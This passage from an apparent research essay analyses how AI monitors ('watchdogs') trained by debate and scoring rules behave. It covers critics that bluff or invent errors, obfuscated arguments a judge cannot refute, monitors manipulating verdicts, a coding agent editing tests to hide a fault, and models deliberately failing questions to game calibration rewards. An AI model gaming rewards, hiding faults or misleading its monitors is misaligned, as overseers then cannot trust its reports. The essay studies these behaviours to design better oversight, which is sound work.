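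One of the four debate runs in that experiment used instructions that encouraged vague accusations. A critic that could not find an error was not supposed to suggest that the solution was correct, because "isolating the mistake is difficult, and you may have missed it." Instead, it had to tell the judge which part of the solution deserved the most attention. This is reasonable for a critic that suspects an error it cannot locate, but the same instructions applied to a critic that had found nothing wrong. The remark about a derivative in the previous section is a vague accusation of this kind. However, these instructions cannot be the main cause of the quibbling, since the "Honest Broker" critics also learned to quibble.

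The most successful vague accusations were the general condemnations that Wells and colleagues' critics learned to make. Against Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, however, the critic made specific false claims, inventing quotations and misreadings. The formula suggests one reason for the difference. Against a correct solution, a vague attack beats an invented error only if v is greater than s0. A judge that cannot check details will often believe invented ones, so the critic has no need to be vague. As the judge gets better at checking, invented details stop working and vague attacks become relatively more attractive. This explanation is tentative, because Wells and colleagues' weaker judge does not fit the pattern neatly and neither team measured how vague its critics were.

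Critics without such incentives can make concrete accusations. When Elasky and colleagues' untrained critics disagreed with a solution, they often gave the judge something to test, such as an input on which the program would fail or a grid that contradicted the proposed rule.

A watchdog would gain little from making concrete criticisms, such as naming the file and line, if the judge does not test them. In the two pairings where debate made no difference, the judges checked even less after reading only the opening statements than after a full debate. One did its own checking in 16% of its correct verdicts, and the other in 25%.

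Complaints about wording are sometimes justified, too. Elasky and colleagues found from transcripts of debates on another set of programming problems that some of the problems' written descriptions did not match the tests used to grade them. A rule against all complaints about wording would have hidden those faults. An accusation about ambiguous instructions can matter just as much for an agent, since what it was allowed to do may depend on how one reads them.

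### Ambiguity and cross-examination

A debater can also make a claim that sounds precise and then change what it means. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, ran into this problem in 2019 when they staged debates in which one person argued honestly for the right answer to a tricky physics question and another argued dishonestly for a wrong one. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Judges did much worse than this in free-form debates, because the dishonest debater could ignore questions, pretend not to understand them or change the subject.

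Barnes and Christiano therefore made each round focus on one disputed claim from the round before. This made evasion harder but exposed a problem with ambiguity. For example, the dishonest debater says there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four. It supports this by saying that three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. Depending on which claim the honest debater challenges, it defends the first by listing 2, 3 and 5 or the second by listing 5 and 7. Each answer is defensible on some reading of "between", but the total counts 5 twice.

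A watchdog could do the same with the claim that the coding agent "tampered with the tests". If the judge asks for evidence, the watchdog can say it means that the agent edited a test file, which is true. If the judge then asks why that is dangerous, the watchdog can say it means that the agent hid a failure it had caused, which may be false. The accused can refute only one meaning at a time. The judge cannot simply rule against whoever speaks ambiguously. Barnes and Christiano found that honest debaters also have to use ambiguous phrases, because they never have enough room to define everything.

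Their remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a claim, the organisers save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which has not seen the debate since then, and quote its answers to the judge. In the primes example, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means. If the answer is "greater than 5 and at most 10", only 7 qualifies and the second claim is false. If the answer is that 5 counts in both ranges, the two counts no longer add up to the total. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

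Human debaters cannot be copied, so Barnes and Christiano had to approximate questioning a copy by letting debaters go back and replay a round after an unexpected answer. Developers can easily save a copy of a watchdog, so the accused in the invoice dispute could ask the copy whether "tampered" means anything beyond the edit to the refund test, and which failure the edit was supposed to hide. This questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the answers that one side chooses to quote. The watchdog should also be able to question a copy of the accused, since an accused that says it "disclosed the change" may be relying on an ambiguous word too.

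Cross-examination also supports the economic argument about disclosure. A judge may not know why an opening statement lacks details, but a watchdog that still gives none when asked directly has had a clear chance to provide them. If the copy replies only that the overall pattern is troubling, the accused can quote that reply.

Barnes and Christiano reported that the method seemed to help in practice, but they did not publish a measured improvement. They were also unsure how it would behave in training. They suspected that the game has no stable solution, because a debater gains if its copies cannot be caught contradicting one another and its opponent cannot predict their answers. One reader pointed out that if a contradiction between copies loses the debate, a debater can ask questions so obscure that two copies of an honest opponent are likely to answer them differently.

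### Accusations too intricate to refute

Requiring detail does not help if the accusation is so detailed that nobody can find the mistake. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes an obfuscated argument as one with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Barnes and Christiano found in their later debates that dishonest debaters could often construct such arguments, and that the judge could not easily distinguish them from honest arguments that were long for good reasons.

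A dishonest debater can defend a false conclusion F by choosing an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claiming that A is true and that A implies F. The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. An opponent who knows that F is false but doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack. The debater can then defend each claim in the same way with a new uncertain statement, which gives four claims with one error among them, then eight, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each with less than a 0.1% chance of being the false one. A judge that checked 20 of them at random would find the error about 2% of the time.

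A watchdog might similarly argue from hundreds of log entries that a coding agent had spent days preparing to sabotage a program. An innocent agent could truthfully deny this, but it might not be able to find which of the watchdog's many inferences was wrong. A true accusation of gradual sabotage could look almost the same, since all of its steps would be sound and the false accusation would have only a few unsound ones. The judge would therefore have to check a large share of the steps to tell them apart.

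Barnes and Christiano had no solution. They concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough for somebody to find a single flaw, or if its conclusion holds unless the argument has many flaws. Word limits give some protection, since a critic with 100 words cannot set out a thousand steps, but a short statement can still summarise a long argument. Buhl and colleagues hope that prover-estimator debate, the form that Guan and Hou's models learned to exploit, will help. One side breaks an argument into claims and the other assigns a probability to each. The method requires that small changes in those probabilities do not change the conclusion.

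### Accusations that a check can refute

A more practical rule requires the watchdog to include with every accusation a check that could prove it wrong. In the invoice dispute, the watchdog might propose restoring the original program and running the refund test with the payment service connected. If the test fails on the original program too, the agent's edits did not cause the fault and the judge rejects the accusation.

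If the judge rejects accusations that don't come with a check, vague ones no longer earn a reward. This rule alone doesn't make the watchdog cautious, because with R = L = 1 it would still gain by making a specific accusation whenever p was above 0.43. A good check also reduces s0, the share of false accusations that survive. If s0 falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.53.

A check on an accusation has to distinguish guilt from innocence. Suppose a result supports the accusation 95% of the time when the agent is guilty and 90% of the time when it is innocent. That result multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.06. If it appeared only 5% of the time when the agent was innocent, it would multiply them by 19. A watchdog rewarded for winning will prefer the first kind of check, since it is likely to support the accusation whether or not the agent is guilty. One safeguard is to ask the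 accused to predict the result before anyone runs the check. If both sides predict the same result, the check cannot settle their dispute.

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method around checkable accusations. A generator writes a text, such as a short biography, and a critic names one fact in it that is likely to be wrong. An external validator checks that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the generator receives 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. The two sides are still direct opponents, but a persuasive tone doesn't help the critic because the validator checks the fact itself. The critic also fails if its accusation doesn't identify a checkable fact.

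One accusation per text can be enough because Wu and colleagues count a text as fully correct only if it satisfies every requirement. If a critic always finds the weakest point, there is no need to check the others.

The method made biographies more accurate. Wu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models to write about 120 people and tested them on 50 others. When the larger model wrote eight sentences per person, the share of its stated facts that were correct rose from 65.3% to 88.9%, and the average number of wrong facts per biography fell from about 12 to 3. A rival method that checked every fact during training reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. Wu and colleagues also applied their method to programming, where the critic proposes a test the code might fail. The method achieved higher average scores than earlier methods with 9% of the training data.

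This is good evidence that opposed rewards need not produce vague accusations when something other than persuasion decides the outcome. But the rewards don't prevent false accusations. A critic facing a flawless biography earns 0 whatever fact it names, and approving the text earns nothing either. The validator protects the generator from these accusations, but it has to check each one. In the 10,000 sessions, a watchdog that always named something would require about 9,990 unnecessary checks. A validator that wrongly upheld one false accusation in a thousand would uphold about ten, which is also the number of dangerous sessions.

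Dangerous behaviour is also harder to validate than a date of birth. A test can show whether an edit broke the refund function but not whether the agent meant to hide it. Wu and colleagues' definition assumes that a bad text fails on at least one identifiable point, but an agent might do harm through twenty actions that each pass inspection. A watchdog that may report only single, checkable faults would have to stay silent about such an agent, even if it strongly and correctly suspected danger. It would need a way to report that suspicion without claiming proof.

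## Can a watchdog be paid to win and still say how sure it is?

A watchdog that suspects danger but cannot prove it could report a probability instead of making an accusation. In the invoice dispute, it might report a 30% chance that the coding agent hid a fault, and the company could then decide whether that justifies an investigation. But a reward for winning gives the watchdog no reason to report its actual estimate.

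Suppose the watchdog attaches a probability to each accusation, but its reward depends only on the verdict: it gains R if the judge upholds the accusation and loses L if the judge rejects it. If the judge ignores the probability, stating 30% earns the same reward as stating 99%, so training favours neither. If the judge treats confidence as a sign of good evidence, stating 99% wins more often, so training favours that. The decision to accuse reveals a little about the watchdog's belief, because the expected reward is positive only above a certain level of confidence, but it does not separate a belief of 50% from one of 95%. Telling the watchdog to be honest would probably not help, since the reward overrode that instruction in the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained.

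The same gap exists in ordinary training on questions with known answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with this reward on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and then asked it how confident it was. Its calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

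### A score that rewards the truth

The usual remedy is a proper scoring rule, a payment that is highest on average when the reporter states its true belief. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. Let y be 1 if the agent did something dangerous and 0 if it did not, and let q be the probability that the watchdog reports. The watchdog receives −(q − y)², so a perfect report earns 0 and every other report earns less. If the watchdog believes that the probability of danger is p, it expects to receive

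−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The watchdog cannot change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when q equals p. If p is 0.3, an honest report of 0.3 earns −0.21 on average, while reporting 0 earns −0.30 and reporting 0.9 earns −0.57.

Squaring the error is essential. If the penalty were the distance between q and y, the average penalty at p = 0.3 would be 0.3 + 0.4q, so the watchdog would do best by reporting 0. It would report 0 for any suspicion below one half and 1 for any suspicion above it.

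### A bet against the accused

Nothing here requires the watchdog and the accused to share an interest. The accused can take the other side of the bet. Choose a baseline probability b, such as the share of similar sessions that turn out to be dangerous, and let the accused pay the watchdog

(b − y)² − (q − y)².

The watchdog gains when its report is closer to the truth than the baseline, and loses to the accused when it is further away. Its average gain is (b − p)² − (q − p)², which is still highest at q = p. With b at 0.1 and p at 0.3, an honest report gains 0.04 on average. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar rule, proposed by Kilgour and Gerchak in 2004, that gives each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. Those rewards also sum to zero, and a forecaster still does best by reporting honestly.

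The bet is less suitable as a reward for the accused. If the watchdog reports a 2% chance of danger, the accused gains about 0.15 if it turns out to be dangerous and loses about 0.01 if it turns out to be harmless. The accused is therefore rewarded for being dangerous when the watchdog underestimates the danger, as it was under the fine for missed threats. A developer could use the bet to score the watchdog and train the accused on something else.

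### The chance of guilt and the chance of conviction

The bet works if y records what the agent did. In a debate, the outcome that arrives first is the judge's verdict, and a developer might be tempted to score the watchdog against that instead. Suppose p is 0.3 and the survival rates are the usual s1 = 0.9 and s0 = 0.2. The judge then upholds the accusation with probability

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

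The watchdog's best report is now 41%, the chance of a conviction rather than of guilt. It would report 20% if it were certain the agent was innocent and 90% if it were certain the agent was guilty. Even a watchdog that knew the truth in all 10,000 sessions would report a 20% danger in each of the 9,990 harmless ones.

If the survival rates never changed, a developer could undo the distortion by subtracting 0.2 from each report and dividing by 0.7, which turns 41% back into 30%. But the rates depend on how persuasively the watchdog argues, and the score gives it a reason to argue for one side. Once the watchdog has reported q, it receives (b − 1)² − (q − 1)² if the judge upholds the accusation and b² − q² if the judge rejects it. The difference is 2(q − b), so whenever q is above b, the watchdog scores higher if the judge upholds the accusation, whether or not the agent is guilty. With q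 at 0.41 and b at 0.1, it scores 0.62 higher.

The watchdog does even better by planning its report and its argument together. If it reports the chance of conviction accurately, its average reward is the squared difference between that chance and b, or about 0.10 here. If it learns to bluff well enough to raise s0 to 0.6, the chance of conviction rises to 69% and its average reward to about 0.35. Its reports would still be perfectly calibrated as predictions of the verdict, so a developer who compared them with verdicts would find nothing wrong. Raising the baseline b to 0.5 creates the opposite problem, because a watchdog that has reported 41% then gains from an acquittal and so has a reason to argue badly.

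Scoring rules were not designed for forecasters who can influence the event they predict. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote McCarthy's explicit assumption, from 1956, that the forecaster has no such influence. Forecasts that do influence the event are called performative. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, when readers will see the prediction before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, the report with the best expected score can differ from the one that would be accurate once published, even when exactly one accurate report exists. In their simulations,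 errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. Those forecasters influenced events only through the number they announced, while a watchdog can also argue for the outcome it has predicted.

Boeken and colleagues suggest asking for conditional forecasts. A forecast that Covid cases will rise may lead to social distancing that proves it wrong, but a forecaster can say how many cases to expect with distancing and how many without. Similarly, a watchdog could say how likely an investigator would be to find danger if one examined the session. This helps only partly, because a forecaster may still try to steer people towards the condition with the most predictable outcome, where average Brier scores are better.

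*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that when two or more forecasters compete in a zero-sum game for accuracy, they have no incentive to influence which action a decision-maker takes. Suppose a second watchdog's report replaces the baseline b. The first watchdog then earns 2(q1 − q2) more from a conviction than from an acquittal, where q1 and q2 are the two reports, and this difference is zero if they agree. The competition removes a reason to manipulate the verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong, and if the developer scores both watchdogs against it, they would agree on 41%.

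The developer therefore needs some cases in which the truth comes from elsewhere, such as planted dangers or independent investigations. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) similarly adds audits to the standard model and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation. The choice of cases to audit also matters. Suppose investigators examine only upheld accusations, and the watchdog is scored only on those. When it believes p is 0.3, about 66% (0.27/0.41) of its upheld accusations are true, so its best report is 66%. If investigators instead choose cases at random, regardless of the report or the verdict, its best report is again 30%.

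### Contests that pay only the winner

A developer might train several watchdogs, score them all against the truth and keep only the one with the best score. This brings back a reward for winning, which can lead forecasters in contests to exaggerate. Witkowski and colleagues imagine two forecasters who put the probability of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first scores better only when the event does not happen, so she expects to win 20% of the time. If she reports slightly more than 90% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she expects 80% of the time.

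Lichtendahl and Winkler had analysed a similar contest in 2007. Their two forecasters received a mix of a proper score and a bonus for coming first, and the bonus typically led them to report more extreme probabilities than they believed. Real contestants also behave strategically. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. He modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then looked for the entry most likely to win a prize.

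Contests can also lead forecasters to understate their confidence rather than exaggerate it. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show that the best forecaster can gain by reporting more moderate beliefs than it holds, however many events the contest covers. This is presumably because a contestant that is already ahead has more to lose from a surprise. They also prove that two contestants will be approximately truthful if they are uncertain enough about the events and about each other's ability.

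Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest cannot strictly reward honesty if it picks its winner without randomness. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a higher chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance is one half plus half the difference between her score and her rival's, where the score for a forecast q and outcome y is 1 − (q − y)². The forecaster who believes 80% now wins 50.5% of the time by her own estimate if she is honest, and 49.4% if she exaggerates to 95%. However, the more accurate forecaster wins only slightly more often than her rival. For many independent events, they propose a separate lottery for each event and a prize for whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of the prize then approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

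Reinforcement learning can resemble either kind of contest. Subtracting the average reward from each attempt's reward, as Wells and colleagues did, resembles Kilgour and Gerchak's payment and keeps truthful reporting the best strategy. Keeping only the highest-scoring attempt amounts to a contest with one prize. Some training methods also divide rewards by their spread within the group. This carries a risk similar to that of dividing scores by their total, which Witkowski and colleagues show removes the incentive for honesty because the total depends on the outcome.

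### Training models to state their confidence

Damani and colleagues added the Brier score to the ordinary reward for correct answers. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. They used HotpotQA questions and sometimes removed the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Compared with the ordinary reward, calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.1%.

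The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six sets of questions unlike those in training, the average calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training. A watchdog whose stated probabilities were off by 21 percentage points on average would still be hard to rely on when only one session in a thousand is dangerous.

The exact form of the reward also matters, because a model can improve its calibration by failing on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0% confidence has made a perfect prediction. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus k times the squared error in the stated confidence. An honest attempt with probability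 p of success earns

p − k·p(1 − p)

on average, while giving up earns 0. With k = 1, the attempt earns p², so trying is always worthwhile. With k = 2, it earns p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model does better to give up on hard questions.

Tan and colleagues tested this on small models, and the results mostly matched the theory. With k = 2, a three-billion-parameter model correctly answered 9.6% of the hard questions in a version of HotpotQA, compared with 21.0% when it was rewarded for correctness alone. On easy questions, its accuracy fell only from 62.7% to 53.0%. It almost entirely stopped giving correct answers on one set of mathematics problems, while on another its accuracy barely changed. With k = 1, accuracy stayed close to the level reached by training for correctness alone. When the reward was the Brier score, with no added reward for correct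 answers, accuracy fell to nearly zero on every set.

A watchdog could exploit the same weakness if it chose its own accusations. It could accuse the coding agent of something absurd and report 0%, or accuse it of editing a file and report 100%, and be perfectly calibrated either way. The developer therefore has to fix the question in advance. If the watchdog must always give the probability that the agent did something dangerous, it can't choose a claim it knows is false, so the Brier score alone is enough.

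Researchers disagree about whether to combine the rewards for accuracy and calibration. Damani and colleagues prove that their combined reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and reports the correct confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the two objectives conflict during training. These claims can both be true, because the proof concerns which behaviour earns the most reward, not how easily training finds it. Ma and colleagues separated the objectives and report the best calibration among the methods they compared, with about the same accuracy as ordinary training.

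The reward for a model's choices can also build in a scoring rule. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that assigns probabilities to a set of options and learns from sampled answers. If the reward is 1 or 0, the model gets the highest average reward by putting all its probability on one option. *SanSi* subtracts the model's probability for the sampled answer from the reward, which on average pushes the model in the same direction as the Brier score. In three training runs, this method had calibration errors of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training, with similar accuracy.

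These experiments provide good evidence that scoring rules can teach models to state useful probabilities about questions with known answers, but none of the models had to persuade a judge or defeat an opponent.

### Critics that know and critics that persuade

Kenton and colleagues trained two critics on true labels, a setup closer to the watchdog's problem. They kept the solver fixed and rewarded one critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong. They rewarded the other when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its critique, so it had to defend right solutions as well as refute wrong ones.

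The classifying critic succeeded, but the one that had to convince the judge improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade. They did not study the transcripts in detail, so the persuading critic may also have been worse at recognising errors. They also warn that the two rewards are not directly comparable. Even so, the experiment gives some reason to ask a critic for its opinion directly instead of inferring it from the verdicts it wins. If Elasky and colleagues are right that debate helps only when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does, that opinion may also be the critic's most useful output.

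However, neither critic's reward encouraged it to report a probability such as 30%. A critic that earns 1 for a correct classification and 0 for an incorrect one does best by calling a solution right if its probability of being right is above one half, and wrong if it is below. Replacing that reward with one based on the Brier score would be a small change and would show whether the critic could also learn to report how likely a solution is to be wrong.

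*Critique-RL* found a similar gap between skills in critics that had no judge to persuade. When their reward depended only on the revised answers, their advice became more helpful, but they remained poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The reward that made their advice more aggressive was 1 when a wrong answer became right and only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right.

The remedy was to train the critic in two stages. In the first, it was rewarded only for correctly judging the original answer. In the second, it was also rewarded for successful revisions and penalised for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. With a small Qwen model on the MATH problems, the resulting critic judged 82.8% of answers correctly, compared with 69.3% for the best rival method. After revision, 48.6% of answers were correct, compared with 46.1%.

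*Critique-RL* shows that one model can learn both to judge and to advise if each skill has its own reward. But both training stages require known answers, and the critic's advice helps a partner that shares its goal. A watchdog rewarded for winning would have to argue that an agent was dangerous even after judging it harmless. That conflict is more direct than any in *Critique-RL*.

### Prover-estimator debate

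Another approach is to make stating probabilities one side's whole job. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed such a game to deal with obfuscated arguments. One player, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only states probabilities. The game proceeds as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
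2. The prover claims that the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few smaller claims that would settle it.
3. The estimator states how likely the various combinations of true and false claims are.
4. If these new probabilities imply that the earlier estimate was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains and the estimator loses the same amount. If they imply an error in the other direction, the prover loses.
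5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 with that claim until it is simple enough for a human to judge. The human's judgement then decides the last payment.

The prover also receives a small reward at the start that depends on how much the estimator agrees with its answer. The stakes grow each round, so an honest prover that eventually exposes a false estimate can recover everything it lost earlier.

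Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the game with a coding AI that defends its changes to a program and a reviewer that estimates where the bugs are likely. A watchdog would act as the reviewer. In the invoice dispute, the accused might argue that the session was safe because the refund test had failed before its first edit, the payment service was unreachable and its notes mentioned the disabled test. The watchdog might give these claims probabilities of 95%, 60% and 99%. If the accused thinks 60% is too low, it can choose that claim and show the connection error as evidence.

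The watchdog never has to find the fault. Suppose the accused offers ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. The watchdog can give each claim a 10% chance of being false and still be certain that one of them is. Whichever claim the accused picks is probably true, so the watchdog's estimate is off by only ten percentage points and its penalty is small. The older form of debate would have required it to name the false claim.

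According to the main theorem, a prover trained in this game will answer almost all questions correctly if several assumptions hold. The prover must be able to answer every smaller claim that an honest argument requires, and the human must judge the final claims correctly. The prover must settle on a strategy first, and the estimator must then find a nearly optimal reply, which requires somewhat more computing power than the prover has. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims cause only small errors in the conclusion. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrected the error.

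Stability is a demanding requirement for an innocent agent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A few flawed studies would not change the majority, so the argument is stable. But an agent that must show that each of twenty steps was harmless has a fragile defence. If the watchdog gives each step a 5% chance of being harmful, those chances can add up to certainty that one was. The game rejects an unstable argument even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, but here it would mean upholding false accusations.

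The estimator's probabilities are also not quite honest reports, because the theorem does not require the estimator to state what it believes. The proof shows that an estimator can find probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth, but a weak prover may leave large errors unexposed. The game is designed to make the prover answer correctly, so a developer who wants calibrated probabilities from a watchdog would still have to test them separately.

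Guan and Hou were the first to try training language models in this game. They used long passages with multiple-choice questions, and a stronger model replaced the human who judges the final claims. After every round of debates, they trained the estimator to improve its Brier score. They updated the prover less often, by reinforcement learning. The estimator's score fluctuated without steady improvement, and its accuracy stayed at around 60%. In a sample debate after training, the estimator's probabilities were all near one half, although it had access to the passage.

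Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can find. They also describe players that exploit each other's weaknesses, but their measurements mostly show that the players failed to learn. The prover barely changed from its starting model, and it often produced smaller claims that had little to do with the original one. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better than the one-billion-parameter model. The stand-in for the human judge also gave unreliable rewards. These problems would have undermined almost any training method, so the experiment is weak evidence against the game. It does show that a proper scoring rule cannot produce calibrated reports when the model is too weak for the task or the labels are unreliable.

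### Separating the arguer from the reporter

A simpler option is to use two models. One, the watchdog, argues the case and is rewarded for winning. The other, the reporter, reads the session record and the debate, then states the probability that the agent did something dangerous. The developer does not show this probability to the judge and scores it with the Brier rule on cases where the truth is known, so the reporter gains nothing from a conviction. The reporter can also learn how far to discount the watchdog's claims, unlike the unchanging judges in the mathematics experiments.

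The developer could have the reporter state a probability before and after reading the debate. If the later probabilities had better Brier scores, the debate would be adding useful information. If they had worse scores, the arguments would be misleading the reporter, and the developer should use the earlier ones.

Using separate models has drawbacks. Damani and colleagues compared their single model with pairs in which one model answered questions and another of the same size learned only to estimate whether the answers were right. The best pair had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on unfamiliar questions, slightly worse than the single model's 0.03 and 0.21, and running two large models is expensive. They suggest that the single model can draw on what it worked out while answering. But their model had no reason to persuade anyone, so the comparison doesn't test the main reason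 for separating a watchdog's two jobs.

A compromise that takes fewer resources is to have one model write down its probability before it argues, then reward the probability by its Brier score against the truth and only the argument for winning. In theory, this gives the model no reason to misreport its probability. But it would often learn to write "5%" and then argue for guilt, and none of these experiments tested whether it would still report its probabilities honestly after much practice at this.

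The reports of a reporter trained on planted cases would also need to be corrected for the base rate. If half of the training sessions are dangerous but only one in a thousand is dangerous in deployment, the developer must divide the reported odds by 999. A report of 90% then becomes about 0.9%. This correction is accurate only if planted dangers look like real ones, and a reporter that has learned to recognise the planting will be confident about the wrong sessions.

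## What do false alarms do to human reviewers?

People eventually have to act on a watchdog's output, whether it reports probabilities or makes accusations. The watchdog's behavior in harmless sessions mostly determines how much they must read and how much of it is true.

Suppose a watchdog has learned to bluff a little. It still accuses the agent in 90% of dangerous sessions, but now also accuses it in 5% of harmless ones instead of 1%. In the 10,000 sessions, it makes 9 true accusations and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its accusations are true. At the usual survival rates of 0.9 for true accusations and 0.2 for false ones, about 8 true and 100 false accusations remain after the rebuttal, which raises precision to 7.5%.

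In general, let π be the base rate, and let a1 and a0 be the shares of dangerous and harmless sessions in which the watchdog accuses. The precision of the upheld accusations is then

π·a1·s1 / [π·a1·s1 + (1 − π)·a0·s0].

When π is tiny, precision depends far more on the product a0·s0 than on anything else. If the watchdog caught all ten dangerous sessions instead of nine, precision would rise only from 7.5% to 8.3%. For half of the upheld accusations to be true, a0·s0 would have to fall to about 0.0008. With s0 at 0.2, the watchdog could then make accusations in only about 40 of the 9,990 harmless sessions.

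If each accusation takes a person 20 minutes to check, the 509 original accusations take about 170 hours and the 108 upheld ones take 36 hours. A reviewer who checks 20 of the original accusations a day would find no real threat on about 70% of days. If the reviewer instead checks 20 a day from those upheld after the rebuttal stage, that falls to about 21%.

Several filters in a row would help much more than one. OpenAI's internal monitoring, for instance, puts an AI reviewer and an investigating agent before its human responders. Three independent filters with the usual survival rates would leave about 4 false accusations and 6 or 7 true ones, and would miss two or three real threats. But filters that read the same record and run on similar models are unlikely to be independent, so an argument that fools one may well fool the next.

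Some alarm systems in use are even less precise than this watchdog. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 alerts issued over 11 months by a West African air traffic system that warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Experts reviewed the alerts and classified 313 as false.

### Answering alarms in proportion

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how warnings lose credibility in *Cry Wolf* (1984), a book of experiments in which people expected an electric shock. In one design, three successive warnings preceded the shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz separated the fear that a warning causes from the action people take, since a false alarm might affect the two differently. That distinction matters for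 reviewers, who may feel no alarm at an accusation and still investigate it. The book also covers attempts to restore a warning's credibility by explaining what caused the earlier false alarms.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye coordination task and interrupted it with cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of all alarms when 25% were true. The other 10% or so answered either all the alarms or none.

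Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor policy when the alarms look alike. If an alarm is true 25% of the time and a person answers a random quarter of the alarms, they make the right choice 62.5% of the time. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. If missing a real emergency is much worse than answering a false alarm, the best policy is to answer every alarm. However bad each kind of error is, either answering every alarm or ignoring every alarm does at least as well as matching.

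A reviewer who matched in this way would check about 8 of the 108 upheld accusations, or 7.5%. If the reviewer chose them at random, they would include on average only 0.6 of the 8 real threats, so the reviewer would miss nearly all the threats that the watchdog and the judge had caught. This extrapolates well beyond the tests by Bliss and colleagues, in which the least reliable alarm was true 25% of the time. An accusation also comes with evidence, which should help a reviewer choose better than at random if the reviewer reads enough of it.

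### A reasonable discount or a tired reviewer?

People ought to trust an unreliable source less. Checking an accusation is worthwhile when the chance that it is true, multiplied by the harm the check would prevent, is greater than the effort of checking. If 7.5% of accusations are true, the harm has to be equivalent to more than about 13 times the work of the check, or about four and a half hours of work for a 20-minute check. A company could then reasonably skip accusations about an untidy test file, but not accusations that an agent is copying customers' data.

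A reasonable discount changes how much evidence a reviewer demands. Fatigue and distraction can make the reviewer worse at assessing the evidence, and these effects need different remedies. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, measures the second effect by d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(s1) − z(s0).

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. A judge with survival rates of 0.9 and 0.2 has a d′ of 1.28 + 0.84, or about 2.1.

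Suppose two reviewers now each uphold only 70% of true accusations. The first has the same d′ as before but has become stricter, and so upholds only about 5.5% of false ones. The second has become worse at telling true accusations from false ones, with a d′ of 1, and upholds 32% of the false ones. Given the 9 true and 500 false accusations, 19% of those the first reviewer upholds would be true, compared with less than 4% for the second. Counting only missed threats would not reveal this difference.

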